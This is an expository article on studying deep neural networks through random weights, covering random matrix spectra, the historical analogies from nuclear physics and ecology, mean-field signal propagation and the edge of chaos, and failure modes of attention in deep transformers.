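# Studying deep neural networks through random weights: methods, results and limits

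## What does it mean to study a network with random weights?

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers. Nearly all of them are weights, multipliers that set how strongly one part of the network acts on the next. Training changes the weights until the function fits a set of examples. Large networks have billions of weights, too many for anyone to explain a network by going through them one at a time. Some researchers therefore use random-weight analysis, which replaces the particular weights with random variables drawn from a probability distribution and derives the network's typical properties.

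Before training, programmers set a network's weights with a random number generator. Training then makes the weights depend on the data, and researchers disagree about how far they can still be described as random.

### The network and its training

In a feedforward network, signals move in one direction through a sequence of layers, each made of many neurons. A neuron takes a weighted sum of the outputs of the layer below, adds a constant (its bias), and passes the result through a fixed function, the activation function σ. For a whole layer, numbered l, this reads

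zₗ = Wₗaₗ₋₁ + bₗ,  aₗ = σ(zₗ),

where a₀ is the input x. The weight matrix Wₗ has a row for each neuron in the layer and a column for each neuron in the layer below. The last layer usually skips σ, and its z is the network's output f(x). Two common choices of σ are tanh, which squashes any number into the range from −1 to 1, and the ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero. Some nonlinearity is essential, since a stack of purely linear layers collapses into a single matrix product.

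Width is the number of neurons in a layer, and depth is the number of layers. In *The Principles of Deep Learning Theory*, Roberts and Yaida (2021) draw a small network with four inputs, three hidden layers of five neurons each and one output, which has 91 parameters. With 1,000 neurons in each hidden layer, it would have over two million, because the number of weights between two hidden layers grows with the square of the width.

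Training needs a measure of error, called the loss. A standard choice is the average squared difference between the network's outputs and the correct answers. Gradient descent computes the derivative of the loss with respect to every parameter and moves each parameter a small step in the direction that reduces the loss. Each step replaces θ with θ − η∇L, where θ is the vector of parameters, L is the loss and η, the learning rate, sets the step size. Liao (2025), in *Random Matrix Theory in Deep Learning*, gives a small example in which a network with 23 parameters learns to separate ten points in the plane. The program sets every parameter to a Gaussian random number with standard deviation 0.5, then takes a million steps with η = 0.05, each based on one point picked at random.

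### Why the starting weights are random, and how large

If the program had instead set every weight and bias to zero, all the neurons in a layer would perform the same computation and receive the same updates. As Roberts and Yaida point out, the network would behave as if each hidden layer had a single neuron. Random starting values make the neurons differ, so they can receive different updates and specialize. This random setting is called initialization.

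How large the random weights should be depends on the layer's width. A neuron with n inputs sums n terms, so if the weights are independent with mean zero and variance v, the variance of the sum is n·v times the mean squared input. An example in *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) uses tanh layers whose weights have a standard deviation of 0.05 at every width. At width 16, n·v is 16 × 0.05² = 0.04, so each layer keeps about 4% of the signal's variance, and after five layers roughly one ten-millionth remains. At width 400, n·v is 1, and the variance of a small signal stays about the same. At width 1,600, n·v is 4, so the variance of a small signal quadruples at every layer until tanh saturates.

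The remedy is to make the weight variance proportional to 1/width, v = C/n, so that n cancels and only the constant C matters. The usual choice is C = 1 for tanh (Xavier initialization) and C = 2 for the ReLU (He initialization). The 2 compensates for the ReLU halving the signal's mean square. *Deep Learning for Solving and Estimating Dynamic Models in Economics and Finance* (2026) explicitly distinguishes this from halving the variance, which is the usual explanation. A standard Gaussian signal has mean square 0.5 after a ReLU but variance of only about 0.34. The mean square matters because the next layer's weights have mean zero.

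### Four matrices and their spectra

The output of a random network on a given input changes with every draw, so most results concern quantities that vary less between draws, especially the eigenvalues and singular values of certain matrices. A matrix turns the unit sphere into an ellipsoid, and its singular values are the lengths of the ellipsoid's half-axes, which are the factors by which the matrix stretches or shrinks along its main directions. A symmetric matrix also has real eigenvalues, which are the stretch factors along directions that the matrix does not rotate, with a minus sign where it flips them. The singular values of A are the square roots of the eigenvalues of AᵀA. The whole set of eigenvalues or singular values is the matrix's spectrum, and for large matrices theorists usually describe it by a density.

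Four matrices come up again and again:

- The weight matrix of a single layer. Its singular values are the factors by which the layer stretches or shrinks a signal before the activation function acts.
- The Gram matrix, which holds inner products between activations. Feed n inputs to a layer of d neurons and collect the activations in a d × n matrix Φ. Then ΦᵀΦ compares data points, ΦΦᵀ compares neurons, and the two have the same nonzero eigenvalues. Those eigenvalues show how many directions the activations spread over, and how strongly.
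- The Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives of the outputs with respect to the inputs. By the chain rule it is a product, which for three layers is J = W₃D₂W₂D₁W₁, where each D is a diagonal matrix of slopes of the activation function. Its singular values tell how much a small change in the input has grown or shrunk by the time it reaches the output.
- The Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss with respect to the weights. Its eigenvalues are the curvatures of the loss along particular directions in weight space, positive where the loss curves upward and negative where it curves downward.

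At initialization, the weight matrix is the easiest to study because its entries are independent. The other three matrices are built from weight matrices, and their entries depend on one another. Pennington and Worah, in *Nonlinear random matrix theory for deep learning*, start from the matrix of activations, Y = f(WX), where W holds the weights, X holds the data and f is the activation function. They treat Y as the basic building block because it appears in the formulas for the output, the Jacobian and the Hessian. The Jacobian matters in practice because its spectrum is closely tied to exploding and vanishing gradients, which have long made deep networks hard to train, as Dadoun, Hayou and colleagues (2025) note in *On the Stability of the Jacobian Matrix in Deep Neural Networks*.

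### The semicircle and Marchenko–Pastur laws

Two classical theorems describe the spectra of large matrices with independent entries. The physicist Eugene Wigner found the first in the 1950s, in work on heavy atomic nuclei. Take a symmetric N × N matrix whose entries are independent apart from the symmetry, with mean zero and variance σ²/N. As N grows, the density of its eigenvalues approaches

ρ(x) = √(4σ² − x²) / (2πσ²)

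between −2σ and 2σ, and zero elsewhere. The graph is a half-ellipse, or a semicircle if one rescales an axis, hence the name semicircle law.

Weight matrices are rarely symmetric and often not even square. For them the relevant result is the Marchenko–Pastur law, which the mathematicians Volodymyr Marchenko and Leonid Pastur proved in 1967. Liao and Mahoney (2025), in *Random Matrix Theory for Deep Learning*, state it for a p × n matrix X with independent entries of mean zero and variance one. Let p and n grow with p/n approaching a constant c. The eigenvalues of XXᵀ/n then have the limiting density

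ρ(x) = √((E₊ − x)(x − E₋)) / (2πcx),  E₋ = (1 − √c)²,  E₊ = (1 + √c)²,

between the edges E₋ and E₊. If c exceeds 1, a fraction 1 − 1/c of the eigenvalues are exactly zero as well. The shape of the entries' distribution hardly matters beyond its mean and variance, a property that goes by the name of universality. The continuous part of a spectrum is the bulk, and any value that stands clear of it is an outlier.

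Take a matrix W with 1,000 rows and 250 columns, whose entries are independent with mean zero and variance 1/1,000. A typical entry is about 0.03 in size and equally likely to have either sign, and knowing 249,999 of the entries gives no help at all with the last one. Yet c = 250/1,000 = 1/4, so √c = 1/2, the eigenvalues of WᵀW run from about 0.25 to 2.25, and the singular values of W run from about 0.5 to 1.5. A fresh draw changes every entry and leaves that range almost exactly where it was. ("About" is needed because the law is a limit. Even for very large real Gaussian matrices, the chance that every eigenvalue falls inside the limiting edges is only some 69%, though the strays land very close to them.)

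We can check part of this by hand. Each column of W has 1,000 entries of variance 1/1,000, so its squared length is close to 1. Any two columns are nearly perpendicular, with an inner product typically around 0.03 in size. WᵀW is therefore close to the identity matrix, whose eigenvalues all equal 1, but its 62,250 small off-diagonal entries spread the eigenvalues around that value. The squares of these entries add up to about 62. Dividing by the 250 eigenvalues gives a variance of about 0.25, or a standard deviation of 0.5 around the mean of 1. This agrees with the Marchenko–Pastur law, whose variance is c, here 0.25.

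Liao and Mahoney trace this mixture of order and disorder to a general fact about high dimensions. A vector of n independent entries with mean zero and variance one tends to lie far from its mean when n is large. Its expected squared distance from zero is n, and two independent draws lie about √(2n) apart. But the average of its entries stays within roughly 1/√n of zero. Similarly, a large random matrix is unpredictable as a whole, but many single-number summaries of it, including averages over its eigenvalues, stay close to their expected values.

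### Three ways of going to infinity

These theorems hold in the limit of infinite size, but a network's "size" is ambiguous because both its width and the number of data points can grow. We can see what difference this makes by treating the 250 columns of the same matrix W as data points and its 1,000 rows as neurons. This describes a layer without an activation function that receives 250 mutually perpendicular inputs of length one, and WᵀW is the layer's Gram matrix across data points.

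When only the width grows, with the weight variance kept at 1/width, the Gram matrix becomes less random. With a million neurons and still 250 data points, c is 0.00025 and the eigenvalues lie between about 0.97 and 1.03. In the limit of infinite width, they all equal 1 and the matrix is no longer random. Liao and Mahoney show that with a nonlinear activation function, the matrix converges to a fixed matrix too, whose entries are averages over the random weights. Mean-field theory uses this limit to replace averages over a layer's neurons with their expected values. The limit is also the setting of lazy training, in which the weights barely change from their random initial values.

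Statistics traditionally keeps the model fixed and lets the number of samples grow. In this limit, the Gram matrix across neurons, divided by the number of samples, converges to its average over the data. The calculation is the same as when only the number of neurons grows, but with the roles swapped, so rows now correspond to samples and columns to neurons.

If both dimensions of W grow in a fixed ratio, c stays at 1/4 and the eigenvalues of WᵀW still fill the range from 0.25 to 2.25, however large the matrix gets. The density of the eigenvalues converges, but the Gram matrix itself does not converge to its average. This is the proportional limit, the usual setting of random matrix theory. It includes the simpler answer as a special case, because the two edges of the range meet at 1 as c goes to zero.

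So whether a width of 10,000 is large depends on the number of inputs. At infinite width, perpendicular inputs give eigenvalues that all equal 1. With ten such inputs, a width of 10,000 comes close, with eigenvalues between about 0.94 and 1.06. With 10,000 such inputs, the eigenvalues range from 0 to 4, so the infinite-width answer is badly wrong. The exact figures apply only to this simplified case, because real data are far more structured than perpendicular inputs.

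Pennington and Worah argue for the proportional limit on practical grounds. They say successful networks tend to have roughly similar numbers of parameters and training samples, perhaps because the extremes overfit or underfit. This supports the limit only loosely, since their theorem fixes the ratios between the input dimension, the number of neurons and the number of samples, and a layer with n inputs and n neurons has n² weights. The number of neurons corresponds to the number of trained parameters only if training changes just the output layer, as it does in the random-feature models to which they apply the theorem.

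Depth stays fixed in all three limits. Roberts and Yaida also consider infinite depth at a fixed width, but dismiss it as "hopelessly complicated and useless in practice".

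## Why might random variables describe a large complex system?

Pennington and Worah defend random weights by analogy with the physical sciences. They write that approximating the constituents of large complex systems with random variables has often led to progress, as in thermodynamics and statistical physics. Because neural networks are also large complex systems, they argue, it is natural to see what one can learn by treating the weights the same way. The analogy makes the method worth trying but doesn't show that it will work.

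Random weights are also worth studying because they define the loss surface at the point where training begins, and because they are the permanent hidden-layer weights in random-feature methods, which train only the output layer. In both cases a random number generator produced the weights, so the theory doesn't depend on an analogy with physics. The analogy matters once training has changed the weights.

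Hanin (2021), in *Random Neural Networks in the Infinite Width Limit as Gaussian Processes*, gives two arguments that some conclusions about random networks carry over to trained ones. Hanin presents the first as a heuristic. Large random matrices match the spectra of heavy atoms surprisingly well, so it is "not unreasonable" to expect some coarse properties of practical networks to resemble those of random ones. The second argument is that networks often have many more weights than training examples, so no single weight needs to move far to fit the data. In some regimes, called lazy training, training provably follows a linear approximation around the random starting weights, though Hanin attaches "several important caveats" about network size and initialization.

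Thermodynamics is a looser precedent for random weights than it seems. The molecules of a gas obey fixed laws, and physicists treat only their positions and velocities as random. In a network, the activations are most like these positions and velocities, and they change with every input. The weights are more like the laws, because they determine how each layer acts on the next. Randomizing the weights therefore randomizes the system itself, an approach physicists first used on a large scale for atomic nuclei.

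### Wigner, Dyson and the heavy nucleus

In quantum mechanics, the energy levels of a nucleus are the eigenvalues of a matrix, the Hamiltonian, which encodes the forces among its particles. Physicists could interpret the lowest levels one at a time. But experiments that fired neutrons at heavy nuclei produced runs of about a hundred consecutive levels somewhere around the millionth. Dyson (1962), in *Statistical Theory of the Energy Levels of Complex Systems. I*, thought it improbable that anyone would ever identify individual levels that high.

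Wigner replaced the Hamiltonian of a nucleus with a random symmetric matrix and studied the statistics of its eigenvalues. In *Characteristic Vectors of Bordered Matrices with Infinite Dimensions I* (1955, reprinted 1993), he wrote that the model behind his calculations had only "a limited similarity" to the one believed to be correct.

Dyson saw that this approach gave up more knowledge of the system than ordinary statistical mechanics does. A gas can be in a huge variety of states, but very few of them deviate much from the average, so there is good reason to expect the average to describe any particular gas. Wigner averaged over different systems, with different laws of interaction, and physicists want to apply that average to one particular nucleus, such as uranium-239. Dyson wrote that the presumption that uranium-239 is a good sample "cannot be compelling", and that only experiment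 could settle the matter. The same problem arises when an average over random networks is applied to one trained network.

The experiments went well for some questions and badly for others. Wigner's model implies the semicircle law for the overall density of levels, which Dyson called "totally unlike the level distribution of a nucleus". The model succeeded on the gaps between neighbouring levels. Let s be a gap divided by the average gap. If the levels fell independently of one another, s would have the density e^(−s), and very small gaps would be the most common. The neighbouring eigenvalues of a random symmetric matrix repel each other, and the density of s is close to

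p(s) = (πs/2) exp(−πs²/4),

which is zero at s = 0. Independent levels would put about 9.5% of gaps below a tenth of the average, and the random matrix puts only 0.8% there.

By 1960, experimenters had measured about 100 levels by firing neutrons at uranium-238, enough to rule out the exponential density. Dyson recalled in an interview with Web of Stories that even the best case, an isotope of erbium, had only about two hundred well-defined levels, too few for a good statistical analysis.

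### Why one draw can stand for many

A theory of an ensemble can describe a single system if the quantity of interest is nearly the same in almost every system drawn from the ensemble. Physicists call such a quantity self-averaging. *Learning by Steering the Neural Dynamics* (2025) defines a quantity in a system of size N as self-averaging if it lies within ε(N) of its average with probability 1 − ε(N), where ε(N) goes to zero as N grows.

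Suppose each neuron in a ReLU layer receives an independent standard Gaussian input. A single neuron's squared activation is unpredictable, since it is zero half the time and can exceed 2. Its mean is 0.5 and its standard deviation is about 1.1. Averaging over 100 neurons keeps the mean at 0.5 but reduces the standard deviation to about 0.11, and averaging over 10,000 reduces it to about 0.011. A researcher can therefore estimate a wide layer's mean square without knowing the individual weights, but would need them to predict what a particular neuron does.

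*Statistical field theory for neural networks* (2019) states that an average over many random networks is close to an average over many neurons in one of them. It adds that people who model the brain with randomly connected networks usually assume this without stating it. *The edge of chaos* (2021) applies the idea to deep networks, where the two averages become equal as the width goes to infinity.

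The exchange fails if the neurons depend on each other too strongly. If all 10,000 neurons had the same output, their average would vary as much as a single neuron does. Even in a random network, neurons beyond the first layer are not independent at finite width, because they all receive the same activations from the layer below. The main step in Hanin's 2021 proof is to show that this dependence is weak enough for the law of large numbers to still apply.

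Wigner's model also relied on universality, the idea that many different models can give the same answer. When they do, it matters less that each one is wrong. Nobody knew the right probability distribution for the entries of a nuclear Hamiltonian, and Dyson considered the assumption that they were independent "artificial". He built a different ensemble out of unitary matrices, and it had the same consequences as Wigner's wherever anyone had compared the two.

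Hanin proves that the outputs of a random network become Gaussian as its hidden layers widen, whatever distribution the weights come from, as long as that distribution has mean zero, the usual 1/width variance and finite higher moments. This follows from the central limit theorem, because a neuron adds up many small independent terms, and the distribution of the sum depends on little except their variance. But each neuron has only one bias, so the shape of the bias distribution still matters, and Hanin has to assume that the biases are Gaussian. The shape of the first layer's weight distribution also affects the result, because the number of inputs stays fixed as the network widens.

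### When the average describes no typical network

Some averages are misleading even for very large systems. Zdeborová and Krzakala (2015), in *Statistical physics of inference*, give an example using Z, a quantity from which physicists compute a system's free energy. At temperature one, the free energy per particle is −log Z divided by the number of particles N. Suppose Z equals e^(−N) with probability 1/N and e^(−2N) otherwise. For N = 100, 99 draws in 100 have a free energy per particle of exactly 2. But the rare value of Z is e¹⁰⁰ times larger than the common one, so it accounts for almost all of the average. Averaging Z before taking the logarithm therefore gives about 1.05, and this figure tends to 1 as N grows.

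The annealed average is found by averaging Z and then taking the logarithm, while the quenched average, here 1.99, is found by taking the logarithm of Z for each draw and then averaging. Zdeborová and Krzakala say that the annealed average is "wrong if one wants to do physics", at least when the randomness is frozen, as it is in a network whose weights stay fixed while it runs. The annealed average is correct when the random quantities fluctuate as fast as the rest of the system. It is also far easier to compute, and mathematicians use it as a bound because it can never exceed the quenched free energy.

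Deep networks are prone to this problem because signals pass through many layers, each of which rescales them. Suppose each layer multiplies a signal's size by either 1.5 or 0.5, with equal probability. The average factor is 1, so the average size never changes. But a typical run of 100 layers has 50 of each factor, and 1.5⁵⁰ × 0.5⁵⁰ is about 0.0000006. The signal nearly vanishes in a typical network, and the average stays constant only because the signal grows enormously in a few networks.

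Hanin (2018), in *Which Neural Net Architectures Give Rise to Exploding and Vanishing Gradients?*, uses the same two words for a related distinction in random ReLU networks. The annealed question is how much a given derivative of the output varies from one random network to another, and the quenched question is how much the derivatives vary within one network. Large variation between networks would mean that no learning rate chosen in advance suits a typical draw, though each network might still have a good learning rate of its own. Large variation within a network would rule out even that. Hanin proves that, for these networks, the two problems occur in exactly the same architectures. This had to be proved case by case because a statement about an ensemble does not automatically apply to its members.

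Random matrix theory had the same gap. In a passage quoted in *random matrices and the Riemann zeta function*, the mathematician Andrew Odlyzko pointed out that the rigorous results on a standard ensemble of complex matrices were averages over the full ensemble. When he wrote, it was a conjecture that a single large matrix would behave similarly.

### May's ecosystems

In 1972, the theoretical ecologist Robert May used random matrices to challenge many ecologists' belief that complexity made ecosystems stable. They believed this partly because a food web with many alternative routes for energy could survive the loss of one. *Lecture notes on random matrix theory* (2026) describes May's paper as "something of a polemic" against this view.

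May considered S species at equilibrium and asked whether a small disturbance would die out. Each species on its own returns to equilibrium at rate 1. Any two species interact with probability C, and the strengths of the interactions are random, with mean zero and standard deviation σ. Near equilibrium the disturbance x follows dx/dt = (A − I)x, where A holds the interactions and I is the identity matrix. It dies out if every eigenvalue of A − I has a negative real part. Allesina and Tang (2012) explain the result geometrically. When S is large, the eigenvalues lie in a disc in the complex plane, centred at −1 with radius σ√(SC). The disc stays to the left of zero, and the ecosystem is stable, if

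σ√(SC) < 1.

With S = 250 and C = 0.1, each species interacts with about 25 others. √(SC) is then 5, so σ must stay below 0.2 for the system to be stable. With 1,000 species and the same C, σ must stay below 0.1. More species, more links or stronger links all make instability more likely.

Yet large ecosystems exist, and May wanted ecologists to look for the "devious strategies of nature" that keep them stable. Ecologists replied that real interactions have structure. For instance, when one species eats another, their effects on each other have opposite signs. Thorne (2026), in *Will a Large Complex System be Stable?*, gives the corrected condition, which for a return rate of 1 is σ√(SC)(1 + ρ) < 1, where ρ is the correlation between the two effects in a pair. If the strengths are Gaussian in size and every pair is predator and prey, ρ is −2/π, about −0.64. The limit on σ for our 250 species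 then rises from 0.2 to 0.55. In the preprint *Stability criteria for complex ecosystems* (2011), with σ = 0.5 and C = 0.1, random ecosystems break the criterion at 40 species and predator–prey ecosystems at 304.

Structure can also make an ecosystem less stable. The published version of *Stability criteria for complex ecosystems* finds that mutualism and competition are destabilizing, and that predator–prey networks are less likely to be stable when they have a realistic food-web layout. *No complexity-stability relationship in natural communities* (2013) found that stability in 119 food webs from around the world depended strongly on the arrangement of the links, which was far from random, but not on the number of species, the number of links or the variance of their strengths.

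Thorne's analysis includes an extreme case that is useful for thinking about networks, in which the two effects in each pair are exactly opposite, so that Aᵢⱼ = −Aⱼᵢ. If we measure the disturbance by the sum of the squares of its components, every contribution that one species makes to this sum through another cancels against the reverse effect, which leaves only each species' own return to equilibrium. The ecosystem is therefore stable with any number of species and any σ, however badly it violates May's condition. Yet the entries above the diagonal can be indistinguishable from independent random numbers, because all the structure is in how they relate to the entries below it.

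### Which premises survive training?

The argument from large complex systems applies only if the system has many parts that depend weakly on one another and if the typical case is worth knowing. Training leaves the number of parts unchanged but undermines weak dependence, because it adjusts all the weights on the same examples to reduce the same loss.

The adjustments can be tiny and still matter. A neuron with 10,000 inputs, each +1 or −1, and random weights of typical size 0.01 has a random weighted sum of typical size 1. Raising each weight by 0.0001 where its input is +1, and lowering it by the same amount where its input is −1, changes the weights by only about 1% but adds 1 to the sum, as much as its typical size. A histogram of the weights would look almost the same. So Hanin's point that no single weight needs to move far is compatible with a large change in what the network computes,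 and lazy training relies on this.

Studying the typical case is harder to defend. An engineer starts with a typical random network, but training turns it into one that random sampling would almost never produce. An untrained network that sorts images into ten classes does about as well as guessing, and people train it to reach one of the rare settings of the weights that do better. Ecosystems that have lasted are also a selected group, so May's condition can be right about random ecosystems and still be a poor guide to real ones.

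This does not rule out Hanin's suggestion about coarse properties. A trained network may compute an exceptional function even if, for example, most of its singular values fall in an ordinary range. But the premises no longer guarantee that its coarse properties are ordinary, so researchers must check each one by measuring trained networks.

### Why a match proves little

Universality makes such measurements hard to interpret. The gaps between nuclear energy levels fit a random matrix because they are insensitive to the details of the forces, so the fit reveals almost nothing about those forces. The gaps between the zeros of the Riemann zeta function, a central object in number theory, also follow random-matrix statistics very closely, even though those zeros involve no randomness. A match therefore can't show that a matrix has independent random entries, because many kinds of matrices and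 other objects would match equally well.

Baskerville (2023), in *Random matrix theory and the loss surfaces of neural networks*, found that the gaps between neighbouring Hessian eigenvalues of real networks follow random-matrix statistics, and used this as an assumption to derive further results. This is legitimate if those results depend only on features the assumption covers. But a statistic that is the same for a random network and a trained one holds no information about what training did, so the finding doesn't show that the networks' weights are still random or that the networks have learned little.

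A mismatch with the random model is more informative than a match. Dyson wrote that it would "not be a disaster" if uranium-239 deviated strongly from the average, because the deviation would show how far the shell structure of the low levels persisted among the high ones. *Beyond Random Matrix Theory for Deep Networks* (Granziol, 2020) found strong deviations in trained networks, whose Hessians have an overall eigenvalue density quite unlike the semicircle.

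## When can a signal pass through a deep random network?

An untrained network's weights are random, so researchers can test the theory's predictions by trying to train the network. The best-known predictions concern depth. A deep network is hard to train if a signal fades or explodes as it passes through the layers, or ends up the same for every input.

Mean-field theory follows two numbers from layer to layer, the size of one signal and the distance between two.

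### The size of one signal

Suppose each layer has n neurons. The weights are independent, with mean zero and variance C/n, and the biases have mean zero and variance B. Papers usually write σ_w² for C and σ_b² for B. Let q be the average of z² over a layer's neurons, where z is a neuron's weighted sum before the activation function σ is applied.

One neuron's z is a sum of n independent terms plus a bias, so its variance is C times the mean squared activation of the layer below, plus B. In a wide layer z is close to Gaussian, so we can replace the average over the lower layer's neurons with an expectation over a Gaussian variable, which is the mean-field step:

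qₗ = C · E[σ(√qₗ₋₁ · g)²] + B,

where g is a standard Gaussian random number. No individual weight appears in the formula, only the two variances and the activation function.

For tanh without biases, signals shrink towards zero if C is below 1. If C is above 1, small signals grow and large ones shrink, so q settles at a fixed value q*. Biases keep q* above zero even when the weights are small. *Exponential expressivity in deep neural networks through transient chaos* (Poole, Lahiri and colleagues, 2016) compared this formula with simulations of individual tanh networks 1,000 neurons wide. The two matched well, and q often settled within four layers.

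### The distance between two signals

A network can keep every signal at a healthy size and still give all its inputs the same output. To see whether it does, take two inputs whose signals at some layer differ by a small vector u. The next layer turns this difference into WDu, where D is the diagonal matrix of slopes of the activation function. Each component of WDu is again a sum of n independent terms, so the same argument as before shows that the average squared difference grows by the factor

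χ₁ = C · E[σ′(√q* · g)²]

at every layer.

With each layer, nearby inputs move closer together if χ₁ is below 1 (the ordered phase) and farther apart if it is above 1 (the chaotic phase). The boundary, χ₁ = 1, is called the edge of chaos. Small departures from it compound with depth. Over 100 layers, χ₁ = 0.9 shrinks a squared difference to about 0.00003 of its starting value, while χ₁ = 1.1 would multiply it by nearly 14,000 if the difference stayed small enough for the formula to apply. In practice the growth stops earlier, and the correlation between the two signals settles below 1.

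Poole and colleagues explain the two phases as a competition. Each layer adds the same biases to both inputs' signals, which makes the signals more alike, while the random weights and the nonlinearity make them less alike. Balancing larger biases therefore takes larger weights. For tanh, the edge lies at C = 1 without biases and at about C = 1.76 when B is 0.05.

The same factor governs training signals. Gradients travel backwards through the same weights and slopes, so the average squared gradient also changes by a factor of χ₁ per layer. It vanishes in the ordered phase and explodes in the chaotic phase. The standard derivation assumes that the backward pass uses a fresh set of random weights, which is false, but Schoenholz, Gilmer and colleagues (2016), in *Deep Information Propagation*, found good agreement when they measured gradients in random networks with 240 layers of 300 neurons.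 (χ₁ gives only the average growth. Some directions can grow far more than others, which takes the full spectrum of the Jacobian to describe.)

### The ReLU without biases

The ReLU makes both formulas easy to work out. Because it halves the signal's mean square, the mean squared activation is q/2. Its slope is 1 half the time and 0 otherwise, so the mean squared slope is 1/2. Without biases, then,

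qₗ = (C/2) · qₗ₋₁ and χ₁ = C/2.

With weight variance 2/width (He initialization), both factors equal 1 and the signal keeps its size at any depth. With a variance of 1.5/width, each layer multiplies the squared size by 0.75, which leaves about 0.3% after 20 layers. Gradients shrink at the same rate on the way back. With a variance of 2.5/width, the squared size grows about 87-fold over 20 layers.

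The ReLU differs from tanh in one respect that is easy to miss. Without biases, changing C rescales both signals equally and leaves the angle between them alone. If ρ is the cosine of that angle, a wide ReLU layer turns it into

f(ρ) = [√(1 − ρ²) + ρ(π − arccos ρ)] / π,

whatever C is. Two perpendicular inputs start at ρ = 0 and reach 0.32 after one layer, 0.49 after two, 0.87 after ten and about 0.95 after twenty. So a variance of 2/width preserves the size of a signal but not the distinctions between inputs, which fade slowly.

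### Curvature and depth scales

Both 2016 papers built on this calculation, but they addressed different questions. Poole and colleagues studied how complicated a function a typical deep network computes. They fed a circle of inputs into random tanh networks and followed its shape. Stretching alone makes a curve flatter, since a circle twice as large bends half as sharply. In the chaotic phase, however, each layer stretches the curve and adds new bends, so the curve gets longer without getting flatter, and its total turning grows exponentially with depth. They proved that in a network with one hidden layer, by contrast, the curve's length (scaled for the number of neurons) can grow no faster than the square root of the width.

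This result concerns what random networks can express. It doesn't show that anyone can train them, and the condition that produces the curvature, χ₁ above 1, also makes gradients explode. Poole and colleagues proposed random networks as a null model, a baseline for identifying what is special about trained ones.

Later that year, Schoenholz and colleagues used the theory to predict how deep a trainable network can be. After l layers, the gap between the correlation of two signals and its limiting value is roughly proportional to e^(−l/ξ). The depth scale ξ is the number of layers over which this gap shrinks by a factor of e, or about 2.7. In the ordered phase, ξ equals −1/ln χ₁, which is about 9.5 layers at χ₁ = 0.9 and 49.5 layers at χ₁ = 0.98, and goes to infinity at the edge of chaos. They hypothesized that a network can train only if its depth is not much greater than ξ, because beyond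 that the output no longer depends on how the inputs were related.

To test this, they trained fully connected networks on MNIST (images of handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs in ten classes). The networks had 10 to 300 layers, and C ranged from 1 to 4 with B fixed at 0.05, so the grid covered both phases. They trained with plain stochastic gradient descent and recorded training accuracy after 200 and 14,000 steps on MNIST and after 2,000 steps on CIFAR-10. They also trained on MNIST with RMSProp, an optimizer that adapts the step size for each weight, and recorded training accuracy after 300 steps. They then plotted multiples of the predicted ξ over the results.

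Networks trained up to a depth of about 6ξ, which is about 57 layers for χ₁ = 0.9 and 300 for χ₁ = 0.98. The same multiple fitted both data sets, both optimizers and all the training lengths. The trainable depth peaked near the edge of chaos, as predicted. But Schoenholz and colleagues took the 6 from the experiment and could not explain it. They judged the fit by laying curves over a heat map, and chose learning rates by depth and optimizer without tuning them separately for each C. The theory therefore predicted how the trainable depth varies with C better than it predicted the depth itself.

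A second experiment used dropout to better distinguish a depth limit set by ξ from one set by gradient size. Dropout switches off a random selection of neurons at each step. Two copies of the same input pass through networks with different neurons switched off, so their signals drift apart. In the theory, any amount of dropout removes the sharp transition and keeps ξ finite. Gradients can still keep a stable size near where the transition was, so a theory based on gradient size alone would predict that very deep networks can be trained there. Switching off just 1% of the neurons limited trainable depth to about 100 layers, consistent with the limit set by ξ.

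The results covered only fully connected networks with bounded activation functions such as tanh. They are approximate at finite width, and the measured gradients differed from the theory mainly near the edge.

### Two ways for attention to fail

Transformers, the networks behind today's language models, need a different version of the theory because they mix information between parts of the same input. A transformer represents a text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words), each of them a vector. A self-attention layer scores every token against every other token, using two weight matrices called the query and key matrices. For each token, the softmax function exponentiates the scores and divides the results by their sum, which gives positive attention weights that add up to 1. The layer then replaces each token with a weighted average of all the tokens, multiplied by a third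 matrix, the value matrix. The important distance is now between two tokens in the same sequence.

Self-attention averages over tokens, which makes them more alike. If the attention weights are nearly equal, every token receives almost the same average and the tokens become nearly identical. This is called rank collapse because a matrix whose rows are all the same has rank one. Dong, Cordonnier and Loukas showed in 2021 that networks made only of self-attention layers collapse this way extremely fast.

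Larger query and key weights spread out the attention scores, which makes the attention weights less equal. Past a certain point, each token attends to only a few others. Before training, the random weights determine which ones, and training has trouble shifting attention to other tokens. This is called entropy collapse because such concentrated attention weights have low entropy.

Giorlandino and Goldt (2025), in *Two failure modes of deep transformers and how to avoid them*, derived both failures from one calculation. At initialization, the attention scores are approximately Gaussian. For a sequence of T tokens, they write the standard deviation of the scores as s = β√(ln T), where β measures the scale of the query and key weights. The attention weights then have the same form as the probabilities in the random energy model, a model from physics in which each state of a system has a random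 energy.

The expected value of e^score comes mostly from scores near s², while the largest of T Gaussian scores is about s√(2 ln T). If s² is below that maximum, the sequence contains many scores near s², so the sum in the softmax stays close to its expected value and no token takes a noticeable share. If s² is above the maximum, scores that large are almost always missing, and the few largest scores present dominate the sum. The threshold is therefore s = √(2 ln T), or β = √2. With 1,024 tokens, this is a standard deviation of about 3.7.

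Above the threshold, the sum of the squared attention weights in a row tends to 1 − √2/β. At β = 1.8 this is about 0.21, the value it would have if each token attended equally to about five tokens, however long the sequence. Cowsik and colleagues had earlier developed a theory that averages the numerator and denominator of the softmax separately. Giorlandino and Goldt point out that this is an annealed average and misses entropy collapse.

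Giorlandino and Goldt's threshold of √2 applies to perpendicular tokens of standard length. The threshold is higher for more similar tokens, so in a network that keeps resetting tokens to standard length, the first layer is the one most easily pushed past its threshold. The formula is exact only for infinitely wide networks and infinitely long sequences, and its derivation uses the replica method, a technique from physics that does not provide a rigorous proof. For real sequences, they expect a gradual change that begins at about half the threshold.

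### The trainability diagram and its test

Below the threshold, attention alone would make all the tokens identical in a single layer, in the limit of long sequences. Real transformers avoid this with skip connections, which add a layer's input to its output. Let α be the strength of the skip connection and v the scale of the value weights (their variance times the width). If two tokens of standard length have cosine similarity ρ, then one attention layer with its skip connection changes the gap 1 − ρ to

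(1 − ρ) / (1 + vρ/α²).

A stronger skip connection slows the collapse. With v = 0.2 and α = 1, each layer divides the gap by at most 1.2, so 60 layers divide it by at most about 56,000. With α = 2, the limits are 1.05 per layer and about 19 over 60 layers.

The full calculation also includes the feedforward part of each block and the normalization. Giorlandino and Goldt ran it for a 60-layer version of BERT, a transformer that learns to fill in missing words, and plotted the result against β and α. The plot has three regions. When β is above √2, entropy collapse occurs however strong the skip connections are. When β is smaller but α is too small, the tokens become identical before the last layer. The network is trainable in the remaining region, where β is small and the skip connections are strong. Of the two limits, only the minimum α depends on the depth.

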